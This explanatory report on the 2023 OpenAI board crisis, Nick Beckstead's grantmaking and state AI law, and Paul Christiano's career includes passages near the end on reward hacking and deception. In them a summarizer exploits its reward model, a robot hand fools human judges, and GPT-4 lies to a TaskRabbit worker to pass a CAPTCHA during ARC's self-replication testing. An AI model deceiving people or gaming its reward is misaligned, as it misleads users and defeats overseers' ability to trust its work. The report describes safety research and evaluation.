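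The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The departing directors won agreement that Altman and Brockman would not return to the board for the time being and that an outside law firm would investigate what had happened.

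Toner said on the 2024 podcast that employees had believed either Altman would return immediately with a board of his choosing or the company would end. She said some also feared retaliation if they did not support him. Both claims may be true, but employees also had little other information to judge by, because the directors had told them almost nothing about why they had acted, partly to protect the people who had confided in them.

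### The call with Anthropic

During the weekend, the directors talked to Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies, with Dario Amodei in charge. If the merger had happened, Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI three years earlier, would have returned to run it. The witnesses disagree about how the talks began and how much Toner wanted them to succeed.

Sutskever placed the merger talks with Anthropic on Saturday, November 18, or possibly Sunday. He said Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He then took part in a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. The Anthropic participants were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not recall. Sutskever was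 very unhappy about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, and Toner as probably the most supportive.

Toner publicly disputed this account when the transcript came out in 2025, as Marketing AI Institute reported. The same article says Sutskever identified her as having suggested the merger, which goes further than his testimony. In her own testimony, she acknowledged a late-night call about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her describing it as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, the whole executive team was threatening to resign, and Murati was no longer willing to serve as interim chief.

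Palazzolo gave a third version that week in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. She wrote that OpenAI's board had approached Amodei, and that the merger was part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. She reported that the board had approached at least four executives about the job, including Amodei and Nat Friedman, the former head of the software company GitHub.

Palazzolo's account of who called whom is the most plausible. The board urgently needed a chief executive and was asking several people. Sutskever was speaking two years later and admitted he did not know who had made contact first. Asked separately whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month, he said he knew only of speculation. It is harder to tell how keen Toner was on the merger. Sutskever opposed it so strongly that he might have seen a colleague who only wanted to explore it as an advocate, and Toner now has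 good reason to play down her interest.

A merger that handed OpenAI to Anthropic was unlikely in any case. Google and Amazon had stakes of up to $6 billion in Anthropic, which The Decoder noted would have complicated matters for Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. But Toner had a conflict of interest in considering the merger even briefly, because Anthropic's president was married to the man who had recommended her for OpenAI's board, and CSET's main funders had invested in the company. Nothing in the testimony suggests that she stood to gain personally, but these ties left her badly placed to judge whether the merger was a good idea.

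### What the investigators concluded

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024 but not the full findings.

According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him. The lawyers criticized the directors for moving quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had believed that removing him would ease management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company.

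Both sides could claim support from this. OpenAI announced that Altman had the new board's full confidence and was rejoining it. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. The statement that safety was not the reason seems at odds with McCauley's six incidents, half of which concerned safety reviews. But the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them about how OpenAI had checked GPT-4 Turbo, not that the model was dangerous.

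The investigation's independence is open to question. McCauley testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and that Taylor had mentioned that he had known Altman for a long time. Zilis, who had left the board before the crisis, was more troubled that the public never learned what the firm had found. Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

### Did a network remove Altman?

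At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, his wife Daniela Amodei, and finally Dario Amodei and Anthropic. The lawyer seemed to hint at a theory that had circulated since the weekend after Altman's firing, that effective altruists had used the board to seize or destroy a company they distrusted.

The theory has more support than its critics usually admit. Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman belonged to the movement. Three of the four safety specialists the board considered came from Open Philanthropy's early circle or its staff. A month after praising Anthropic in print, Toner was discussing whether it should take over OpenAI.

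But the theory does not explain the vote. Toner and McCauley had two votes and needed four. D'Angelo's link to Moskovitz was a seat on a software company's board, and his own quarrel with Altman explains his vote well enough. Sutskever fits the theory worst. Only weeks before the vote, he had been open to removing Toner. Texts in Heath show that he owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares, and he hated the idea of a merger with Anthropic. He had also wanted Altman gone for a year, and his memo relied on evidence from Murati, who had no part in the movement either. The board's first choice to replace Altman was Murati, not Amodei. None of these witnesses described Karnofsky, Moskovitz or Anthropic as involved in the decision to dismiss Altman.

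The shared background probably mattered more after the vote. Toner took literally the idea that OpenAI existed for its mission and might have to be sacrificed for it, and she could see its closest competitor as a possible partner. Most executives would have found both ideas absurd, but they were not unusual among people who had spent years thinking about catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy had wanted someone with those concerns on OpenAI's board at a critical moment, but it had not planned for the rest of the company to refuse to go along.

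The alternative explanation, that the directors acted on what they had seen for themselves, is closer to the truth but only partly right. They knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the fund. D'Angelo knew what Altman had said to him about Poe, and McCauley knew whether she had said Toner should leave. For much of the rest, including the alleged lie about GPT-4 Turbo, they relied on Sutskever, who relied on Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her claims with others involved, because it had not occurred to him, and that he knew of no director who had spoken to the people his memo named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

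The directors had good grounds for distrusting Altman but had not assembled a case that would persuade anyone else. They could have hired a law firm before the vote instead of after it. Toner has answered that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything, and his ability to rally the company that weekend suggests she was right. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, which is compatible with her account. The need for secrecy explains why the directors did not warn Altman, but not why they had so little ready to show the staff when they announced his dismissal.

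### Power on paper

The board had the legal right to refuse Altman's return, and no court overruled it. But it could not make the staff work for anyone else or stop Microsoft from hiring them, as Microsoft had offered to do. Under its 2023 agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft also had rights to the technology OpenAI had developed, apart from artificial general intelligence. The employees could have continued much the same work at Microsoft, leaving the directors in charge of an almost empty company.

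If OpenAI had been destroyed, most of its researchers would have continued their work at a company that had no nonprofit board and answered to shareholders who expected a return. This weakens Toner's argument that OpenAI's destruction could have served its mission, which would have made sense if the work had stopped.

The staff also had a financial reason to support Altman. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire everyone, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying the employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares. OpenAI had promised investors nothing when it set up the for-profit company, but it had given hundreds of employees a large stake in its growth. Those employees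 could sincerely believe that Altman was good for both the mission and their savings.

Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote. Zilis recalled its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying because she had fought to keep OpenAI independent. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about making his return conditional on new directors whom Nadella would approve. The jury sided with OpenAI, and, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle whether the four directors had been right about Altman.

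In a paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School count only three for-profit companies that gave guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's guardians used that power fully once, when they fired Sam Altman as chief executive, and four days later they negotiated their own departure.

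## Nick Beckstead: from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Future Fund and state AI law

Nick Beckstead influenced the AI field by deciding who got grants, and never sat on an AI company's board. He worked first at Open Philanthropy and then at the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency businesses that funded it. He now leads the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that lobbies state governments for AI safety laws.

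### The far future and a second grant to MIRI

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then earned a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University. According to his EA Forum biography, he helped found the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He pledged to give half of his after-tax income until retirement to fight poverty in the developing world.

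His 2013 dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, pointed toward different causes. He argued that humanity's descendants could continue to exist for millions of years or longer and vastly outnumber everyone alive today. If their lives matter as much as ours, even a small chance of improving the course of that future could be worth more than a large, certain benefit now. The dissertation became an early text of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority.

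Some philosophers reject the argument because they do not think it is good in itself to bring more happy people into existence. Nobody will ever be able to check whether a grant made the far future better, so a funder who accepts the argument has to rely heavily on its own judgment and that of people it trusts.

In 2016 Beckstead had led the review of MIRI, the theoretical research institute, that ended in a lukewarm grant of $500,000. In October 2017 he investigated a second grant, of $3.75 million over three years, which was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It came to $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had turned down the first time.

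Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons for the change. The more important was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom the field generally and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that Open Philanthropy had made more AI grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

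On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research. It made the grant because it now saw a real chance that the work would prove extremely valuable, especially as so few others were doing anything like it. This applied the reasoning of Beckstead's dissertation to grantmaking. It is a defensible way to fund research, since most research fails, but one enthusiastic review had changed the outcome, and it counted for so much partly because of the advisers' opinion of the reviewer. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

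### How the Future Fund gave money away

Beckstead became chief executive of the FTX Foundation in November 2021. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose businesses soon also invested in Anthropic. Three of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, made major contributions.

The foundation launched its Future Fund in late February 2022. The FTX Future Fund (2022) announced that it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could spend up to $1 billion. Beckstead ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young economics graduate; Ketan Ramakrishnan, a philosopher and lawyer; and Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Avital Balwit joined within a few months.

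The team treated its first year as a test of ways to give away large sums quickly. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) described three. In an open call, anyone could apply during a three-week window. Staff also chose some projects themselves. The team was most excited about the third method, regranting, in which it gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and let them propose recipients. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours.

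One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student who soon had to decide whether to accept a law firm's offer. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours for Leach to work on biosecurity, and he turned the firm down. Open Philanthropy would have taken longer, because an investigator there had to ask colleagues for permission to express "strong interest".

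| How the fund chose | Grants and investments by mid-2022 | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60, worth $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15, worth $5 million |
| Staff choice | 25 | $73 million | 1, worth $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76, worth $20 million |

The amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly. A handful of staff directly chose the recipients of more than half the money, so the fund was less decentralized than its publicity suggested. In AI, however, regrantors made most of the grants and allocated more than half of the money. Their largest AI grant was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant based on a language model, but many others were small. More than 20 promising students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research, mainly on AI safety. Through the open call,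 the fund gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, for work on alignment.

Beckstead and his colleagues thought the regrants had gone well. They would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, but would probably have been happy to fund about 80% of them by value. So the regrantors mainly found good candidates rather than backing ideas the staff would have rejected. The team was less pleased with the open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund accepted 4% of them, and the process took a lot of staff time and attracted fewer new founders than the team had hoped.

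This was the fund's own assessment after four months, too early to know what most of the projects would achieve. The regranting scheme also had a questionable incentive, because the fund paid regrantors partly according to how much they gave. The fund did not publish their names, which protected them from people seeking money but also made it hard for outsiders to notice when a regrantor was funding a friend.

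The fund's two best-known leaders, Beckstead and MacAskill, also had conflicts of interest. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) reports that the fund gave about $33 million, roughly a fifth of what it had awarded, to organizations connected to MacAskill. This included $17.9 million for Longview Philanthropy, where he was on the advisory board, and $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead was on the boards of the centre's parent organization, Effective Ventures, when FTX collapsed. The grants may still have been good ones.

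### How large it was

By September 1, 2022, the fund had committed either about $160 million or about $210 million, depending on how one reads its figures. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reported $160 million from staff and another $50 million from regrantors, while Fortune (2022) gave $160 million as the total. The lower figure fits better with the numbers from June, when the fund had committed $132 million, including regrants, and expected to grant about $25 million more soon. To reach $210 million, it would have had to commit almost $80 million more over the summer, after the open call had closed.

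Both totals include money the fund had promised but not yet paid when it collapsed. Large donors often pay in installments. For example, another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, put on hold payments that the news organization ProPublica was expecting in April 2023 and April 2024.

By June, the Future Fund had committed $20 million to AI, about 15% of its total. It had committed more to effective altruism itself, its largest category at $34 million, and to preventing and surviving biological disasters, at $30 million. Even so, the fund was quickly becoming a serious rival to Open Philanthropy. Its AI commitments over about four months were not far short of Cotra's estimate of $25 million for Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in all of 2022, though the Future Fund's category was broader than technical safety. The new fund also gave researchers another place to apply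 for funding while Open Philanthropy was short of grantmakers.

That mattered for the field's independence because, before 2022, a researcher who had fallen out with Open Philanthropy had few other sources of large grants. The Future Fund gave its regrantors some freedom to disagree with its staff, though its head came from Open Philanthropy and many of its grantees came from the same movement.

### The collapse

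In early November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which could not pay them. The whole Future Fund team resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

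In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms", but said they did not yet know what had happened. They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its commitments and apologized to the people who had been counting on them. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

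People who had already received money risked having to return it. A bankrupt company's lawyers can often recover gifts it made before it failed, even from charities that did nothing wrong, because the company got nothing of value in return. Grantees who had spent the money on salaries could not easily repay it.

ARC, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, decided in November 2022 to return its $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures later settled with the FTX estate and paid it $26.8 million, the full amount its British and American branches had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records a suit against two other grantees in the same community, the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong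 forum.

In a July 2023 suit against Bankman-Fried and other executives, the estate's lawyers also alleged that the foundation "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). That may be what the executives wanted from it, but it is a poor description of the staff's work, since they had funded hundreds of projects, many too obscure to improve anyone's image.

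### The warnings from 2018

Beckstead had reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried well before going to work for him. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) first reported some of this history a week after the resignations. TIME reported it in more detail in March 2023.

Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried in 2017. Its early staff came largely from effective altruism. In April 2018 she and three other executives confronted Bankman-Fried. In a document they prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and resisting proper accounting. They offered to buy him out if he resigned, and he refused. All four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

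Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had warned Beckstead, MacAskill and Karnofsky around that time. They said the warnings covered Bankman-Fried's honesty, his inappropriate relationships with subordinates, and his maneuvering to own the whole firm despite an agreement to share it. One senior member of the movement said Beckstead and MacAskill both had "significant amounts of evidence that Sam was not ethically good". Another person recalled Bankman-Fried boasting that "Will and Holden would believe me over you".

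Beckstead and MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that Effective Ventures had commissioned. Karnofsky did not respond. Effective Ventures said the law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at the organization had known of the fraud. Beckstead had recused himself from board business concerning FTX since the collapse. He left both of the organization's boards in August 2023 because the recusal kept him out of so much of their work.

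The investigation answers the more serious charge, which almost nobody had made. TIME itself reported that nobody had accused the movement's leaders of a crime, and that none of those who gave warnings in 2018 and 2019 had foreseen fraud on such a scale. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the break-up at Alameda. Beckstead might also say that he took the job three years later, and that by then professional investors, who had more access to FTX's accounts than he did, had also misjudged the company and put large sums into it.

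But those investors had not necessarily heard what Beckstead had. The early staff complained of missing records and of a boss who treated all the money as one pool, and missing customer money destroyed FTX. Even without predicting a crime, Beckstead could have responded to those complaints by asking for an outside audit, or by asking Bankman-Fried to put each year's money into a separate charity before the fund promised it to anyone. This would not have protected the grants from the bankruptcy lawyers, but it would have kept the fund from promising money that FTX had not yet provided. He knew such arrangements well from Open Philanthropy.

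The foundation also showed small public signs of disorder. University administrators posted questions under the launch announcement because they needed basic facts about the foundation to process applications. One, from the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm the foundation's status as a charity. The foundation may simply have been new and disorganized because it was moving quickly.

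Other people in the movement weighed similar information and made similar choices. After Beckstead and colleagues resigned, a commenter speaking for Lightcone wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that almost everyone they had asked had told them to assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. Lightcone had taken his money anyway. The commenter thought it acceptable to take money from people of poor character, and better to spend their money than a good funder's. Another commenter had asked the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and heard only that Alameda's early break-up had been hard. Some people had therefore received detailed warnings, while others had heard almost nothing. The movement depended on personal trust to decide whom to fund, and people who thought Bankman-Fried might retaliate were reluctant to put their names to what they knew.

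### Where the team went

Two of Beckstead's four colleagues went to frontier labs. Balwit joined Anthropic and became chief of staff to Dario Amodei. Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever helped lead, to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, and had earlier annoyed the company by telling its board that its security was inadequate. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI would soon match human researchers, and then started an investment fund based on that forecast. Ramakrishnan went to teach at Yale Law School, and MacAskill returned to research on the long-term future.

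The fund's staff could easily have made these moves without any plan. They had spent a year meeting people who worked on AI safety, their employer had suddenly collapsed, and the labs were hiring quickly after the release of ChatGPT. But the moves did leave a former Future Fund employee working closely with the head of a company in which the fund's donor had been one of the largest investors.

Beckstead worked as a consultant on AI governance and safety rather than going to a lab. He then worked at the Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's nonprofit, before founding the Secure AI Project with Thomas Woodside.

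### State laws

The Secure AI Project's best-known success is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), written by Senator Scott Wiener, which became law in 2025. In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and organizing support. The State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 listed three sponsors: the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, a group that began as a youth movement for AI regulation.

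At that stage, the bill would require large AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and would give legal protection to employees and contractors who raised the alarm about risks. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. In a press release from Encode AI, Woodside cited a state report on frontier AI as evidence of a growing consensus that the largest developers should be open about their safety practices.

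Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. A later analysis by the California State Assembly shows that they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Developers with revenue below $500 million got lighter reporting duties. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally, though they must give the state confidential summaries. This last change matters because a company can use its strongest model internally for months before the public hears of it.

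A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, so the law works mainly by making information public. It also lets each developer write the safety framework it must follow, a weakness raised in the debate over version 3 of Anthropic's policy. The law still improves on a voluntary promise, because a company that misleads the public about its safety plans can now face a penalty.

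Other states have taken a similar approach. The California State Senate describes New York's RAISE Act as building on SB 53, and in 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety auditors.

In 2026 the Secure AI Project turned to Republican-controlled states. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), the project and Encode registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee before Republican legislators there introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. Encode also gave $10,000 to the campaign of Utah legislator Doug Fiefia days before he introduced that state's bill. The Trump administration opposed state regulation of AI and tried to stop the efforts in all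 three states.

The Examiner presented this as a left-wing campaign, noting that Beckstead had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and that its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major Democratic donor. The group's policy director had also worked there. A spokesman for the group replied that it supports legislators of both parties, that the public overwhelmingly favors such rules, and that many officials approach the group first.

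There is good evidence that the two groups coordinated, but coordination between allies is ordinary lobbying. The evidence that the bills were left-wing is much weaker, since Republicans introduced them and their requirements closely resemble what several AI companies already do voluntarily. A more serious criticism is that the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and CSET lists its supporters. Without a similar list from the Secure AI Project, outsiders cannot tell whether people with shares in an AI company are funding the lobbying for laws that will govern it.

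## Paul Christiano: research, government and OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano helped start the practice of having outsiders test AI companies' models, and he went on to run such tests for the US government. State laws like SB 53 mostly leave the companies to test their own models and report what they find. In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the charity that controls OpenAI, where he sits on a committee that can stop the release of a model.

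Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. He was still a student when Open Philanthropy began consulting him.

| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| 2012 to at least 2017 | Technical adviser, in some capacity, to Open Philanthropy (at first called GiveWell Labs) |
| 2017 to 2021 | Head of alignment research at OpenAI |
| From 2021 | Founder of ARC, and its head in November 2026 |
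| September 2023 to April 2024 | Trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| From April 2024 | Head of AI safety at US AISI |
| By September 2026 | Senior technical adviser at CAISI, the successor to US AISI |
| From September 9, 2026 | Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee |

### Learning from human feedback

Christiano first became known for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that he, Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced in 2017. People choose the better of two attempts at a task, and the AI system learns from their choices.

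RLHF turns those choices into a reward using a second network, the reward model, which scores each attempt. If two attempts score *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Researchers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices. They then train the main system to earn high scores, ask people to compare its new attempts, and repeat. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

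At OpenAI, Christiano's team applied the method to language models. By 2020 it had models whose summaries of online posts people preferred to summaries written by humans. But in the same experiments, when the team trained a model too hard against the reward model, its summaries kept scoring higher while people's opinion of them fell, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

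Human judges also make mistakes. In one of the 2017 tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded.

OpenAI later used RLHF to make GPT-3 follow instructions and to train ChatGPT. Some people who worry about AI risk therefore blame Christiano's safety research for speeding up the race. He answered in a January 2023 essay that companies could have got much of the benefit in simpler ways, such as training a model to imitate good answers, and that researchers had to try the obvious method before they could study how it fails. His second point is stronger, because the first is hard to check and ChatGPT's success suggests that an agreeable model was worth a lot commercially.

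### ARC and what a model knows

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 and founded ARC to work on a more dangerous version of the robot hand problem, in which an AI system understands a situation better than the people judging it, so they may reward it for fooling them.

In December 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu of ARC described the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, and the owners can see inside only through a camera. The system can predict the results of any plan. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners would see a diamond and approve the plan. The system would have predicted the theft, so the information the owners need would be somewhere in its network.

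Training the system to answer questions, using cases where people know the right answer, may not fix this, because two different systems would do equally well in that training. One reports what it knows, and the other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when people have been fooled, and those cases can't be in the training data because nobody knows the right answers. Christiano and his co-authors called the task of getting the first kind of system "eliciting latent knowledge".

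ARC offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but the problem is still unsolved. It has since moved toward mathematics, looking for ways to predict a network's behavior from its internal structure instead of only from examples. Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans. He hopes AI systems will find the answer themselves as they improve (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

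### Testing GPT-4

For ARC's other, more practical project, OpenAI gave a small team led by Beth Barnes access to GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could survive on its own by copying itself to new computers, making money and paying its running costs. It broke the question into smaller tasks, such as setting up a language model on a rented server or tricking a particular person into giving up a password.

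The team concluded that GPT-4 could not do it. The model managed some of the steps but was unreliable over a whole task. In one incident that became famous, it needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. With a researcher's help, it asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve one. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight.

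The result was weaker than it sounded because ARC tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released and could not give the model extra training on the tasks, as someone determined to misuse it might. ARC also had no right to test the model. OpenAI had invited it and could have ignored its findings. Even so, it was new for an outside group to examine a leading model for a specific danger before the public could use it. ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude.

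Barnes's team became the independent nonprofit METR in December 2023. By then it had considered what a company should do when a model passes one of the team's tests, and had worked out the idea of a responsible scaling policy with Karnofsky. Anthropic's first such policy, in September 2023, treated early signs that a model could act and spread on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards, so Anthropic had adopted ARC's test for GPT-4 almost directly into its rules.

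Christiano supported these policies but did not think they were enough. In an October 2023 essay, he wrote that even very good ones would leave a large risk, and that a lasting, worldwide and well-enforced pause would reduce it further. He saw the policies as a step toward regulation.

### Anthropic's first trustees

Anthropic announced the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, including Christiano, in the same month as its policy. All five had some tie to Open Philanthropy, which had launched Jason Matheny's think tank, CSET, and given more than $100 million to Evidence Action, the charity Kanika Bahl ran. Zach Robinson had been Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, and Neil "Buddy" Shah came from GiveWell. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy for years and is married to Cotra, who was by then making its technical AI safety grants.

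The trust is supposed to judge Anthropic independently. Its members were independent of the company's shareholders but not of the circle its founders came from, and the husband of Anthropic's president had led Open Philanthropy for years.

According to Anthropic's page on the trust, Christiano stepped down in April 2024 to join the government. The trust first used its main power the following month, when it chose a director for Anthropic's board.

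### The dispute at NIST

The US AI Safety Institute was a new part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency best known for precise measurement. In March 2024, before the government had announced any role for Christiano, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the institute.

At least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation told VentureBeat that staff feared Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly made the appointment directly, although the job was not a political one, and one source said the department had rushed it through without anyone knowing. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to VentureBeat's requests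 for comment when it published the story.

It also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He thought Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work President Biden's executive order had given the institute, including work on the risk that AI would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But he also understood why scientists used to careful measurement were nervous about testing for hypothetical dangers. He said that if the institute's best people were about to quit, Raimondo should consider what she would lose.

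Raimondo went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety that April, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He was responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. By then, Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, was treating the staff opposition as rumor and calling the VentureBeat report controversial. That headline misstated his job, since Kelly ran the institute. VentureBeat had not said how many people had made the threat, and no NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment.

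The evidence is too thin to show a staff revolt, because two sources could have been describing a few angry colleagues or a large group. The staff who objected had a fair complaint about procedure if the secretary really had picked the head of a scientific program without telling the scientists. House Science Committee members from both parties had already questioned NIST's procedures in December 2023, when they criticized it for planning research grants for the new institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was RAND, which Matheny led.

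Ars Technica also reported that Christiano was known for predicting a 50% chance that AI would end in "doom", but this left out much of what he had said. In an April 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The higher figure included disasters such as wars fought with new technology. He made clear that these were personal guesses, and a scientist could reasonably dislike them. But they had little bearing on his ability to test whether a model gives useful help with a bioweapon.

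Christiano's links to the companies whose models the institute tested were a more ordinary problem. He had run a research team at OpenAI and had been a trustee of Anthropic until the spring of 2024. That August the institute agreed with both companies to test their models before release, and by the end of the year it and its British counterpart had tested one from each.

When the Trump administration planned layoffs in February 2025, Fortune (2025) warned that they could force the institute to close, because most of its staff were so new that they were still on probation. The institute survived, and in June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano stayed on, eventually as a senior technical adviser. The administration attacked effective altruists for spreading "doom" but kept employing Christiano, one of the people critics had most often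 called a doomer, presumably because it still wanted someone who could test the models.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's board considered Christiano for a seat in 2023, before the crisis over Sam Altman. A different board appointed him three years later and put him on a committee that had been created since.

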